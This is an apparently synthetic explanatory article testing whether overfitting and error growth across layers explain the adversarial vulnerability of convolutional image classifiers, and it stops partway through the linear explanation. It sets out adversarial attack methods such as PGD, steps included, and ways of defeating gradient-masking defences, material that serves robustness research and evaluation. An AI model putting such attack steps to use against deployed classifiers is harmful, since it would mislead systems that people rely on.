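# Overfitting, error growth across layers, and the adversarial vulnerability of convolutional neural networks

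## The explanation under test and the terms it uses

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from labelled pictures to sort new pictures into classes. Such networks have long been the standard tool for recognising objects in images. A well-known weakness is that an attacker can make them misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these altered pictures adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

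One common explanation combines two claims. The first is that the network has overfitted, which means that it has fitted its training pictures in ways that make it worse on new ones. The second is that a small error at the input grows from layer to layer until it changes the network's answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) already listed overfitting among the early explanations and rejected it. KDnuggets' *Adversarial Examples, Explained* still used it in 2018 for linear classifiers, saying that the boundary between two classes tilts too far when it separates the training data perfectly. The usual name for the second claim, the "error amplification effect", comes from *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017).

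People tend to state all this in one breath, but it contains four claims:

1. Convolutional networks overfit their training data.
2. Overfitting makes adversarial examples possible.
3. Small changes to the input grow on their way through the layers.
4. That growth makes adversarial examples possible.

A network could overfit badly and still have adversarial examples for some other reason. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists several candidate explanations, including local linearity, reliance on predictive but fragile features, and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

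### From pixels to class scores

An image enters the network as an array of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. A 3-by-3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights. At each position the layer multiplies every weight by the number underneath it and adds up the products and a constant. The sum becomes one entry in a new grid, called a feature map. The entry is large where the patch of image resembles the pattern in the filter. The layer uses the same 27 weights at every position, whereas each unit in a fully connected layer would need 3,072 weights of its own.

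*Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) attributes the use of convolution to this saving. A classifier needs many training examples to learn from large images, and with too few it learns features specific to the training set. Researchers therefore adopted convolution partly to reduce overfitting, so the claim that convolutional networks overfit is less obvious than it sounds.

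A nonlinear step follows the filters, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Pooling layers then shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. Later layers apply the same steps to the feature maps of earlier ones, so each of their entries depends on a wider patch of the original picture. In Inception v3, the network that Liao and colleagues studied, global average pooling follows the topmost convolutional layer and reduces each feature map to its mean. A final linear layer takes weighted sums of those means to produce one score, called a logit, for each class. The network's answer is the class with the highest logit.

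### Perturbations and margins

A perturbation is the change that an attacker adds to an image, and a norm measures its size. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. If an attacker changes one pixel of a two-pixel image by 0.03 and the other by 0.04, the perturbation has an l2 norm of 0.05 and an l-infinity norm of 0.04.

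On real images, a change can be within the usual limit for one norm but far over the usual limit for the other. The usual l-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Shifting all 3,072 numbers in an image by that amount produces an l2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the usual l2 limit of 0.5. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the reader knows the norm and the limit.

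The change needed to misclassify an image depends on its margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. If a cat picture has logits of 5.0 for cat and 3.2 for dog, and all its other logits are lower, the margin is 1.8. The attack succeeds once the margin drops below zero.

### Overfitting and the generalization gap

The usual symptom of overfitting is a generalization gap, the difference between performance on training data and on test data. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, one small network misclassified none of the handwritten digits in its training set and 1.64 percent of those in the test set, a gap of 1.64 points. A linear classifier they trained with a very strong penalty on its weights misclassified 21.2 percent of training digits and 20 percent of test digits. It did slightly better on the test digits than on the training digits, but it was much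 less accurate than the network on both.

A gap between training and test performance does not by itself establish overfitting. One also has to show that a looser fit would have done better on new data. The gap can also be measured on attacked images, where it can differ widely from the same network's gap on clean images.

Some writers use "overfitting" more broadly. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes models that reach high test accuracy without learning robust features as "effectively overfitting to the data distribution". This nearly contradicts the ordinary definition, because the models do well on test images from that same distribution. Experiments can test the claim that overfitting causes adversarial examples only if the word has its narrower meaning. With the wider meaning, the claim is nearly true by definition, because any pattern that works on real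 data but fails under attack counts as overfitting.

### How far a layer can stretch a difference

A convolution is a linear operation, equivalent to multiplication by a large matrix with many repeated entries. The operator norm of that matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. Suppose a layer receives two numbers, triples the first and halves the second. A difference of (0.1, 0) becomes (0.3, 0), while a difference of (0, 0.1) shrinks to (0, 0.05). The operator norm is 3. Whether a perturbation grows by that full factor depends on its direction, which the attacker can choose.

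The Lipschitz constant extends the idea to nonlinear functions. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. For the ReLU it is 1, since replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. Multiplying the constants of all the stacked layers gives an upper bound on the network's constant. A local Lipschitz constant considers only inputs near a given image and can be far smaller.

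The margin and the local constant together give a guarantee against small perturbations. If cat's lead over dog can change by at most 6 per unit of perturbation anywhere near the cat picture, then with a margin of 1.8 no perturbation shorter than 0.3 can change the classification from cat to dog. Growth alone therefore does not determine whether a network is vulnerable. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that multiplying all logits by a positive constant leaves every decision unchanged. Multiplying them by ten makes each perturbation's effect on the output ten times larger, but it also makes the margin ten times larger, so an attacker still needs a perturbation of the same size.

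Liao and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring growth relative to the clean signal. For a clean image $x$, a perturbed image $x_p$ and the activations $f_l$ of layer $l$, they computed

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(x_p) - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

with the sum of absolute values as the norm. Relative and absolute growth can disagree. Let the clean activations be (1, −3) and the perturbed ones (1.2, −3). The difference is 0.2, or 5 percent of the clean signal. After a ReLU the activations are (1, 0) and (1.2, 0). The difference is still 0.2, but it is now 20 percent. This may be why *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019), which tracks a sensitivity ratio, attributes error amplification to the ReLU layers and a dampening effect to the convolutions.

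### Three meanings of "error propagation"

The phrase "error propagation" can refer to at least three processes in a neural network, only one of which is a possible cause of adversarial vulnerability.

Backpropagation is used during training. The program compares the network's output with the correct label, then works backwards through the layers to compute how much each weight contributed to the error. It does this by passing derivatives from the output towards the input. A typical problem in deep networks is that these derivatives shrink along the way, which the lecture notes *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describe as the vanishing-gradient problem.

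Rounding errors occur because computer arithmetic keeps a limited number of digits. Each layer introduces a little error, and later layers amplify it. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) estimates the total error by multiplying the norms of the weight matrices and summing over the layers where errors enter. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026) defines amplification as the relative change in the logits per unit of relative change in the input, and relates it to depth. The mathematics is close to that of adversarial perturbations, which probably explains some of the confusion between the two. Rounding errors differ in that they enter at every layer and nobody chooses their direction.

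The common explanation refers to the growth of an input perturbation. The perturbation enters once, at the pixels, and travels forward through fixed weights. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018) describes this as a chain of linear approximations in which, to first order, the change at each layer is the change at the previous layer multiplied by the current layer's matrix of derivatives. The approximation is good for very small perturbations, but it can fail when the first-order effect is zero, because the higher-order terms then matter. From here on, "perturbation growth" means only this process.

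### How an attack works, and what robust accuracy measures

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of both their attacks and their training method. Under an l-infinity limit of ε it runs as follows:

1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within ε of it.
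2. Run the network and compute the loss, a number that is large when the correct class gets a low probability.
3. Use backpropagation, carried all the way down to the pixels, to find which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss. The weights stay fixed.
4. Move every pixel by a small step α in that direction.
5. Project: pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
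6. Repeat from the second step until the iterations run out.

In symbols, with $L$ for the loss and $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

If a pixel starts at 0.500 and can change by at most 0.031, it can take three upward steps of 0.01. A fourth step would take it to 0.540, so the projection returns it to 0.531. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε from the clean image.

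Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so in practice researchers run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on some of those images. Certification methods prove a lower bound, which is often far below the true value.

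Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think that PGD gave a robust accuracy close to the true one. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture proved too optimistic for networks in general. Croce and Hein identified two weaknesses in PGD, the fixed step size and the loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very near 1, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. In one published defence, nearly every entry of the gradient vanished this way. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no decision, was enough to make PGD effective again and reveal a much lower robust accuracy.

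Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images for which the earlier attacks failed. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Another searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and the last uses only the network's outputs, without gradients. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percent lower for 13 models.

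RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test. Salvatore and colleagues report that an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a common convolutional network, correctly classifies 94.78 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images and 0 percent under attack at 8/255. This is typical of models without robust training. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all such models to below 10 percent. An early edition of the RobustBench leaderboard also lists four published defences with robust accuracy of 1.35 percent or less. The best CIFAR-10 entry under the l-infinity limit in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) is a WideResNet with 93.6 percent clean and 75.28 percent robust accuracy.

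Even AutoAttack can greatly overestimate a defence's robustness. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, examined a defence that gives every real class a dummy partner and counts an answer of "dummy cat" as "cat". AutoAttack tends to push images into the dummy partner of their true class, which still counts as correct. The defence's accuracy was 58.61 percent under AutoAttack and 29.52 percent under an attack that pushed images away from both the true class and its dummy.

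The choice of perturbation limit also affects how defences rank. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend plotting robust accuracy against perturbation size, because the curves of two models can cross. When they changed the l2 limit from the benchmark's value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

### What would count for or against each claim

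Whether a convolutional network overfits depends on how its accuracy on clean test data changes with training. The network was overfitting if that accuracy rises when training stops earlier or regularization is stronger, but not if it keeps rising as the network fits its training set more closely.

Testing whether overfitting contributes to adversarial vulnerability requires an experiment that varies overfitting and measures vulnerability. One could train the same network with and without wrong labels to memorise, then attack both versions. If the attack is equally strong against both, lower robust accuracy in the network that memorised wrong labels would show that overfitting contributes to vulnerability. It would not show that overfitting is necessary for vulnerability, and a single counterexample would be enough to disprove that claim. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial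 Perturbations* (2026) offers a strong counterexample because it concerns networks with random weights, which have had no training data to overfit.

The choice of baseline is important when measuring perturbation growth. Liao and colleagues compared adversarial images with images containing random noise. They found that even after a denoiser had removed much of an adversarial perturbation, the remainder grew far larger than the noise by the top layer, though their curves average only 30 images. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) instead uses harmless image transformations as the baseline. Most of the amplification there occurs at a small number of layer transitions, which fits poorly with the idea that error grows steadily with depth.

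The claim that error growth causes the vulnerability is the hardest to test, because every successful attack must change the logits enough to reorder them. Adversarial examples therefore produce a large difference at the last layer by definition, so that difference is weak evidence about the cause. A better test would limit the growth while preserving the margin, and then check whether robust accuracy rises under a strong attack. Evidence against the claim would include an adversarial example for a one-layer classifier, which has no successive layers for error to grow across.

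## Why convolutional networks can overfit, and when they do, from 1989

Researchers have used convolution to limit overfitting since at least 1989, when Le Cun, Boser and colleagues trained an early convolutional network to read digits from US zip codes in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. They argued that a fully connected network powerful enough for the task would have far too many parameters (the weights and constants that training adjusts) to do well on new digits. Their rule was to use as few parameters as possible without weakening the network too much.

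Their first layer takes a grid of 28 by 28 pixels and outputs four feature maps of 24 by 24 units, or 2,304 units in all. If every unit had a weight for every pixel plus a constant, the layer would need 2,304 × 785 = 1,808,640 parameters. Connecting each unit only to a 5-by-5 patch reduces this to 2,304 × 26 = 59,904. Weight sharing, which uses the same 26 parameters for every unit in a map, reduces it further to 4 × 26 = 104.

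The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 parameters, and its training set contained 9,840 digits. It misclassified 1.1 percent of the training digits and 3.4 percent of the test digits. The group had pruned it from a design with four times as many parameters, presented in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989).

### AlexNet had fifty parameters per image

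By 2012 the ratio of images to parameters had reversed. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network now known as AlexNet, which won that year's contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million images. A label chosen from 1,000 classes carries about 10 bits of information, so the labels supplied about 12 million bits, too few to determine 60 million parameters without considerable overfitting.

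Most of those parameters were in the three fully connected layers, the first of which had more than all the other layers combined. Going by the filter sizes, the five convolutional layers had about 2.3 million weights, less than 4 percent of the total.

Krizhevsky and his coauthors used two main methods to reduce overfitting. The first was data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images. They cropped random 224 by 224 pixel patches from 256 by 256 pixel images, mirrored some of them, and varied the colours. Cropping and mirroring made the training set 2,048 times larger, though the copies were very similar. They wrote that without cropping and mirroring, overfitting would have forced them to use a much smaller network.

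The other method was dropout, which sets each unit's output to zero with probability one half during training, so that no unit can depend on the presence of another. They applied it to the first two fully connected layers, where most of the parameters were. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

### Networks can memorize random labels

Such measures are forms of regularization, which is anything that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Another common form is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. To test whether regularization was what kept large networks from memorizing their training sets, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every training image a random label. These labels had no relation to the images, so a network could fit them only by memorizing them.

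The experiments used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and the same training settings as for the true labels. The random-label runs used no regularization. The networks were small versions of AlexNet and Inception, both convolutional, and some fully connected networks. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Network | Parameters | True labels, test: crops and weight decay | True labels, test: no regularization | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
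|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.05 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.22 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | not tested | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

Random guessing would get 10 percent of test images right, so the networks had memorized the labels without learning anything that helped on new images. Convolutional networks could even fit images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, the larger Inception v3 fitted 95.20 percent of more than a million random labels, and 91.18 percent with dropout and weight decay. Regularization did sometimes prevent memorization, as with the small AlexNet, which failed to fit random labels when trained with weight decay.

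The experiment rules out the explanation that large networks work because they are effectively simple models despite their size. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a simple model should have a small generalization gap, so with random labels it would have to do badly on the training set as well as on new data. These networks fit the randomly labeled training set almost perfectly.

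Networks trained on true labels can still generalize well. With no regularization and 33 parameters per training image, the small Inception network classified 85.75 percent of test images correctly. The fully connected network had slightly more parameters and also fitted its training set perfectly, but it classified only 52.39 percent of test images correctly. So the advantage of convolution can't be only that it reduces the number of parameters. It also seems to steer training towards solutions that suit images.

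Regularization mattered more on ImageNet. Removing all of it lowered Inception v3's test accuracy from 77.84 to 59.80 percent, and restoring data augmentation alone raised it to 72.95 percent.

### Test error can fall again after it rises

According to the textbook account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gets larger. It falls while the model is too simple for the data, then rises as the model starts to fit chance patterns in the training set. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found that test error often peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit every training example, and then falls again, typically below the bottom of the U. They called this double descent.

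Their explanation is that very few of the functions a model at the threshold can represent fit all the data, and those few tend to be erratic. A larger model can represent many functions that fit, and training tends to find a smooth one. In one illustration, they fitted ten points with 40 random features and then with 4,000. The larger model had the smoother curve, and the norm of its coefficients was about 159, compared with 695 for the smaller model.

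The neural networks in their experiments were fully connected. They also suggested that ImageNet might be too large for double descent to matter, since fitting it exactly might take about a billion parameters. That estimate looks too high, because Inception v3 fitted nearly all of the random ImageNet labels with far fewer parameters.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same curve in convolutional networks. They varied the number of filters per layer in ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, and trained each version on CIFAR-10 with 15 percent of the labels deliberately made wrong. Test error peaked among the networks barely large enough to fit the training set. The standard ResNet18 was past the peak.

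Training time has a similar effect. Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. This number goes up with longer training as well as with more filters. What happens to test error during training therefore depends on the size of the network:

- In a small network that never fits the training set, it keeps falling.
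- In a medium-sized network that only just fits the training set, it falls and then rises, so stopping early helps.
- In a large network it falls, rises and falls again, sometimes ending lower than its first minimum.

Much of this depends on wrong labels. With the original CIFAR-10 labels, Nakkiran and colleagues saw a plateau instead of a peak as they widened the networks. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports that ResNet18's error rose strongly and then fell again during training when more than 2.5 percent of labels were wrong, but that this pattern did not appear at any width when fewer were. CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, produced a peak without added label noise, perhaps because its labels are more ambiguous.

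Stopping training early is the usual precaution against wrong labels, and *On Optimal Early Stopping* (2022) found that the best time to stop is earlier in wider ResNets. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* notes that double descent appears when training uses neither early stopping nor regularization, which may be why practitioners seldom noticed it. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, data augmentation alone shifted the peak in test error to larger networks, because augmented data are harder to fit, but did not remove it.

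### When fitting noise is harmless

Past the peak, a model can fit wrong labels exactly and still predict well. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this is possible for a linear model with more parameters than training examples. They studied the parameter setting with the smallest l2 norm among the many that fit the data exactly.

The answer depends on how the inputs vary. In most data, a few directions vary a lot from one example to the next and many others vary very little. Let $n$ be the number of examples, $k$ the number of strong directions, and $\lambda_i$ the variance along direction $i$, in descending order. Provided there are enough weak directions, the extra test error caused by noisy labels is, up to a constant factor, the variance of the noise multiplied by

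$$\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R_k}, \quad \text{where } R_k = \frac{(\lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \cdots)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2 + \lambda_{k+2}^2 + \cdots}.$$

$R_k$ is a count of the weak directions. It equals their actual number if they all have the same variance and is smaller if a few of them dominate. In plain terms, overfitting is benign under three conditions:

- There are far fewer strong directions than training examples.
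- There are far more weak directions than training examples, and no small group of them dominates.
- The weak directions together do not add so much variance that they obscure the true pattern.

Suppose there are 100 examples, five directions with variance 1, and 10,000 directions with variance 0.001. The expression then equals 5/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.06, so the noise does little harm even though the model fits all of it. With only 100 low-variance directions, the second term alone would be 1.

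Label noise does little harm because the model fits each wrong label by making tiny adjustments along thousands of weak directions. A new example varies only slightly along those directions, and in an unrelated pattern, so the effects of the adjustments mostly cancel out. However, an attacker could choose a perturbation that makes them add up.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to image classifiers. Bartlett, Long and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply directly to deep networks, even very wide ones that behave almost like linear models. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), which extends the theory beyond the l2 norm, shows that whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the data are Gaussian, and photographs are not Gaussian. Overfitting was also not entirely benign when Zhang and colleagues trained real networks on CIFAR-10 with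 a growing share of random labels. The networks still fitted all the labels, but test error rose steadily.

### Growing weights are not a sign of growing overfitting

A network's weights usually keep growing during training, which might look like a symptom of overfitting. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) trained an AlexNet on CIFAR-10 without regularization. Throughout training, they tracked the generalization gap, which they called the excess risk, and the product of the layers' operator norms, which bounds the network's Lipschitz constant.

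Training on random labels produced both a larger product and a larger excess risk than training on true labels, so the product reflects how much a network has had to memorize. But the product kept growing after the excess risk had levelled off. Dividing the product by the margin removed this growth, because the correct class's lead was increasing as the network stretched differences between inputs more and more.

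Their theorem has the same ratio in it. For any margin $\gamma$, with high probability,

$$\text{test error} \le \left(\text{share of training examples with margin at most } \gamma\right) + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\|X\|\,R}{\gamma\, n}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\|X\|$ measures the overall size of the training inputs, and $R$ is the product of the norms times a correction factor. The $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms, and a small term for the chance of failure is left out here. Multiplying all logits by a constant leaves the bound unchanged, because $R$ and the margins grow together. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky used the bound to compare datasets and networks, not to predict actual error rates.

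In a small experiment, adding random noise to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins changed the predicted label in 5.86 percent of cases, compared with 0.04 percent for images with high margins. This suggests that margins matter for stability, but random noise is a much weaker test than an adversarial attack.

### What memorizing networks do with new images

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, studied how networks that have memorized random labels classify unseen images. They trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the same random labels but different starting weights. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, they became more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Networks trained on true labels mostly agreed on both training and test images.

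This is evidence against the idea that a memorizing network gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. If all the networks did that and measured similarity the same way, they would give matching labels to new images too.

Memorizing random labels also took longer than learning true ones. The number of passes through the training set needed to fit 95 percent of the labels closely followed $a + b/n$ for $n$ training images. With the batch size and learning rate held fixed, $b$ was about 75,000 for every kind of data, while $a$ was 10.3 for true labels and 34.7 for random ones. The formula gives about 12 passes for true labels and 36 for random ones with the full 50,000 images, and about 59 for random labels with only 3,125. Random labels therefore took fewer passes to memorize when there were more of them, which Attri and Guth could not explain. Doubling the number of random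 labels did require a network about a third wider.

Memorization of real labels is harder to measure, because a network may classify a training image correctly without having memorized it. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), which compares vision models across scientific fields, scores memorization as the probability of classifying an image correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. If those probabilities are 95 and 20 percent, the score is 0.75. A high score does not necessarily mean overfitting, because memorizing an unusual but correctly labelled image may help the network classify similar images later. Memorizing a wrong label is likely to reduce accuracy.

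### When overfitting lowers clean accuracy

On ImageNet with true labels, Zhang and colleagues found that Inception v3 could lose test accuracy by training for too long. With weight decay but no data augmentation, its test accuracy peaked at 72.57 percent and ended at 67.18 percent. With no regularization, it peaked at 63.16 percent and ended at 59.80 percent. Using the test set to pick the peak exaggerates the loss a little, but is unlikely to explain a five-point drop. On CIFAR-10, they saw no potential benefit from stopping early, even though the networks fitted the training set perfectly.

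The risk of overfitting is greater with small datasets. A hospital may have only a few hundred labelled scans of a rare disease, and a network with millions of parameters can memorize all of them, including irrelevant details such as the marks left by one scanner. Krizhevsky and colleagues considered overfitting the main concern on Caltech-101, a small collection of photographs. A common remedy is fine-tuning, which starts from a network trained on a large dataset and continues training on the small one. If fine-tuning goes on too long, the network can still memorize the small dataset, because longer training increases the number of examples it can fit. Double descent helps little here, because a second fall in test error cannot make up for information that the few training images lack.

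Convolutional networks are therefore prone to overfitting when trained on few images, on wrong labels, or on ImageNet without augmentation. That is a poor description of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with clean labels, which can reach 100 percent training accuracy without any loss of test accuracy. Yet the accuracy of these ordinary classifiers falls to almost zero under adversarial attack.

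## The first adversarial examples and the case against overfitting, 2013 to 2016

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues tested whether networks that do well on new photographs also tolerate tiny changes to them, as one would expect. They searched for the smallest change to each image that would make a network give a wrong answer they had chosen. They found a barely visible change that worked for every image they tried, in every network they studied, and concluded that overfitting alone could not explain this vulnerability.

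### Searching for the smallest change

For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they wanted the perturbation $r$ that solves

$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m,$$

where $f$ is the network's answer and $m$ is the number of pixel values. The first condition demands the wrong answer, and the second keeps every pixel within the legal range.

This is hard to solve directly, because the answer jumps from one class to another and gives an optimizer no slope to follow. They therefore replaced the first condition with a penalty and minimized

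$$c\,\|r\| + \text{loss}(x+r,\, l)$$

over the same pixel range. The loss is small when the network gives the label $l$ a high probability, and $c$ sets the cost of distance. If $c$ is too large, the image stays where it is and keeps its class. If $c$ is too small, the image changes class but moves further than it has to. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains, the method searches for the value of $c$ that gives the closest adversarial example. A standard optimizer called L-BFGS does the minimization for each value. It can miss the best solution, so the true smallest change may be smaller still.

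They measured each perturbation by its distortion, the square root of the mean squared pixel change. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in brightness. They picked the altered pictures they published at random, and AlexNet classified all of them as "ostrich". The attack also worked on a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from unlabelled YouTube images.

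*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) repeated the attack and found somewhat larger distortions, averaging 0.0107 for VGG16, another convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

### Vulnerability without overfitting

Most of the measurements in the 2013 paper use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, each 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale. The table shows five of the classifiers, and its last column gives the average distortion needed to make a classifier misclassify every training image.

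| Classifier | Weight penalty | Training error (%) | Test error (%) | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0001 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 0.062 |
| Linear | 0.01 | 10 | 9.4 | 0.10 |
| Linear | 1 | 21.2 | 20 | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.00001 or less | 0 | 1.64 | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.00001 or less | 0 | 1.54 | 0.065 |

Szegedy and colleagues included the linear classifier with a penalty of 1 to test whether extreme regularization would eliminate adversarial examples. Its error rates show that it had not overfitted, but it still had adversarial examples. Regularization did make attacks harder, with an average distortion of 0.14, more than double the roughly 0.06 for the two networks with zero training error.

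The linear classifier with the weakest penalty is just as informative. Its training and test errors differed by only 0.7 points, and it was nowhere near fitting its training set exactly. Yet it was about as easy to attack as the networks that did. It also had no hidden layers, so its vulnerability cannot have come from an error growing on the way through them. (The same paper calculated how far each layer of AlexNet could stretch a perturbation, which became the starting point for work on perturbation growth.)

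### Transfer between networks with different training data

Suppose a network is vulnerable because it has fitted chance patterns in its training set. A second network trained on different images would fit different chance patterns, so a perturbation made for the first network should harm the second no more than random noise does. Memorization does differ between networks in this way. The networks that Attri and Guth trained on random labels disagreed more and more about new images. If a perturbation works on both networks, which is usually called transfer, the cause has to be something they share.

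Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 digits and trained one network on each half, both with two hidden layers of 100 units. They made adversarial versions of the test digits for the first network and gave them to the second. It misclassified 5.9 percent of them, compared with 2.4 percent of digits with Gaussian noise about as large as the adversarial changes.

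That is a small effect, but these perturbations were barely large enough to cross the first network's boundary. When the group enlarged them to a distortion of 0.1, the second network's error rose to 43 percent. Gaussian noise of that size produced an error of only 2.7 percent. Overfitting to particular training images can't explain the difference, because the two networks shared no training images.

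Changing the training data, however, reduced transfer much more than changing the network's design did. A third network, with a different number of units but trained on the same half of the data as the first, misclassified 98 percent of the enlarged examples. Overfitting to the particular sample may therefore contribute to the vulnerability. Because both halves came from MNIST, the experiment also could not test the role of patterns peculiar to that dataset as a whole. Relying on such patterns would not be overfitting in the narrow sense, however, because they would also help on the test set.

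None of these three networks was convolutional. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, ran a similar test on networks with four convolutional layers. They divided the MNIST training data into five separate sets of 10,000 digits, trained a network on each, and made adversarial examples by changing each pixel by up to 0.3. At least 49 percent of the examples made for one network also worked on any other. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, the rate was above 94 percent. A change of 0.3 is large, so these rates are weak evidence about barely visible perturbations.

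*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested transfer on colour photographs, using ResNet18 networks with about 95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. It looked for a single perturbation that would make a network misclassify 20 images of one class as another. Pixel perturbations worked almost as well on other networks as on the ones they were made for, but perturbations of an inner layer's activations transferred much less. Apparently the networks respond similarly to pixel changes but encode images differently internally.

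Averaging several networks is another way to test whether adversarial errors come from quirks of individual networks, because unrelated quirks should cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST from different random starting points and combined their answers. The combined networks had an error rate of 91.1 percent under an attack designed for the whole group, and 87.9 percent under an attack designed for just one member. All twelve shared a training set, so the result concerns random variation in training, not the choice of training images.

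### Why isolated pockets were an unlikely explanation

Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation for any of this. They guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to almost every image, much as rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every real number.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, made the analogy concrete with a rule for telling positive numbers from negative ones. The rule is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. A number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational, so the rule looks perfect when tested on random numbers, yet every number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. They pointed out that the analogy does not explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

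The idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets also fits poorly with their transfer between networks, since both networks would need the same pockets in the same places. If adversarial examples were isolated points, a little extra noise should usually restore the correct classification. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) found that neither Gaussian noise nor blur readily did so.

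### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler cause in 2014. A linear classifier computes a score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. If $w$ is the list of weights and $\eta$ the perturbation, then

$$w \cdot (x+\eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta .$$

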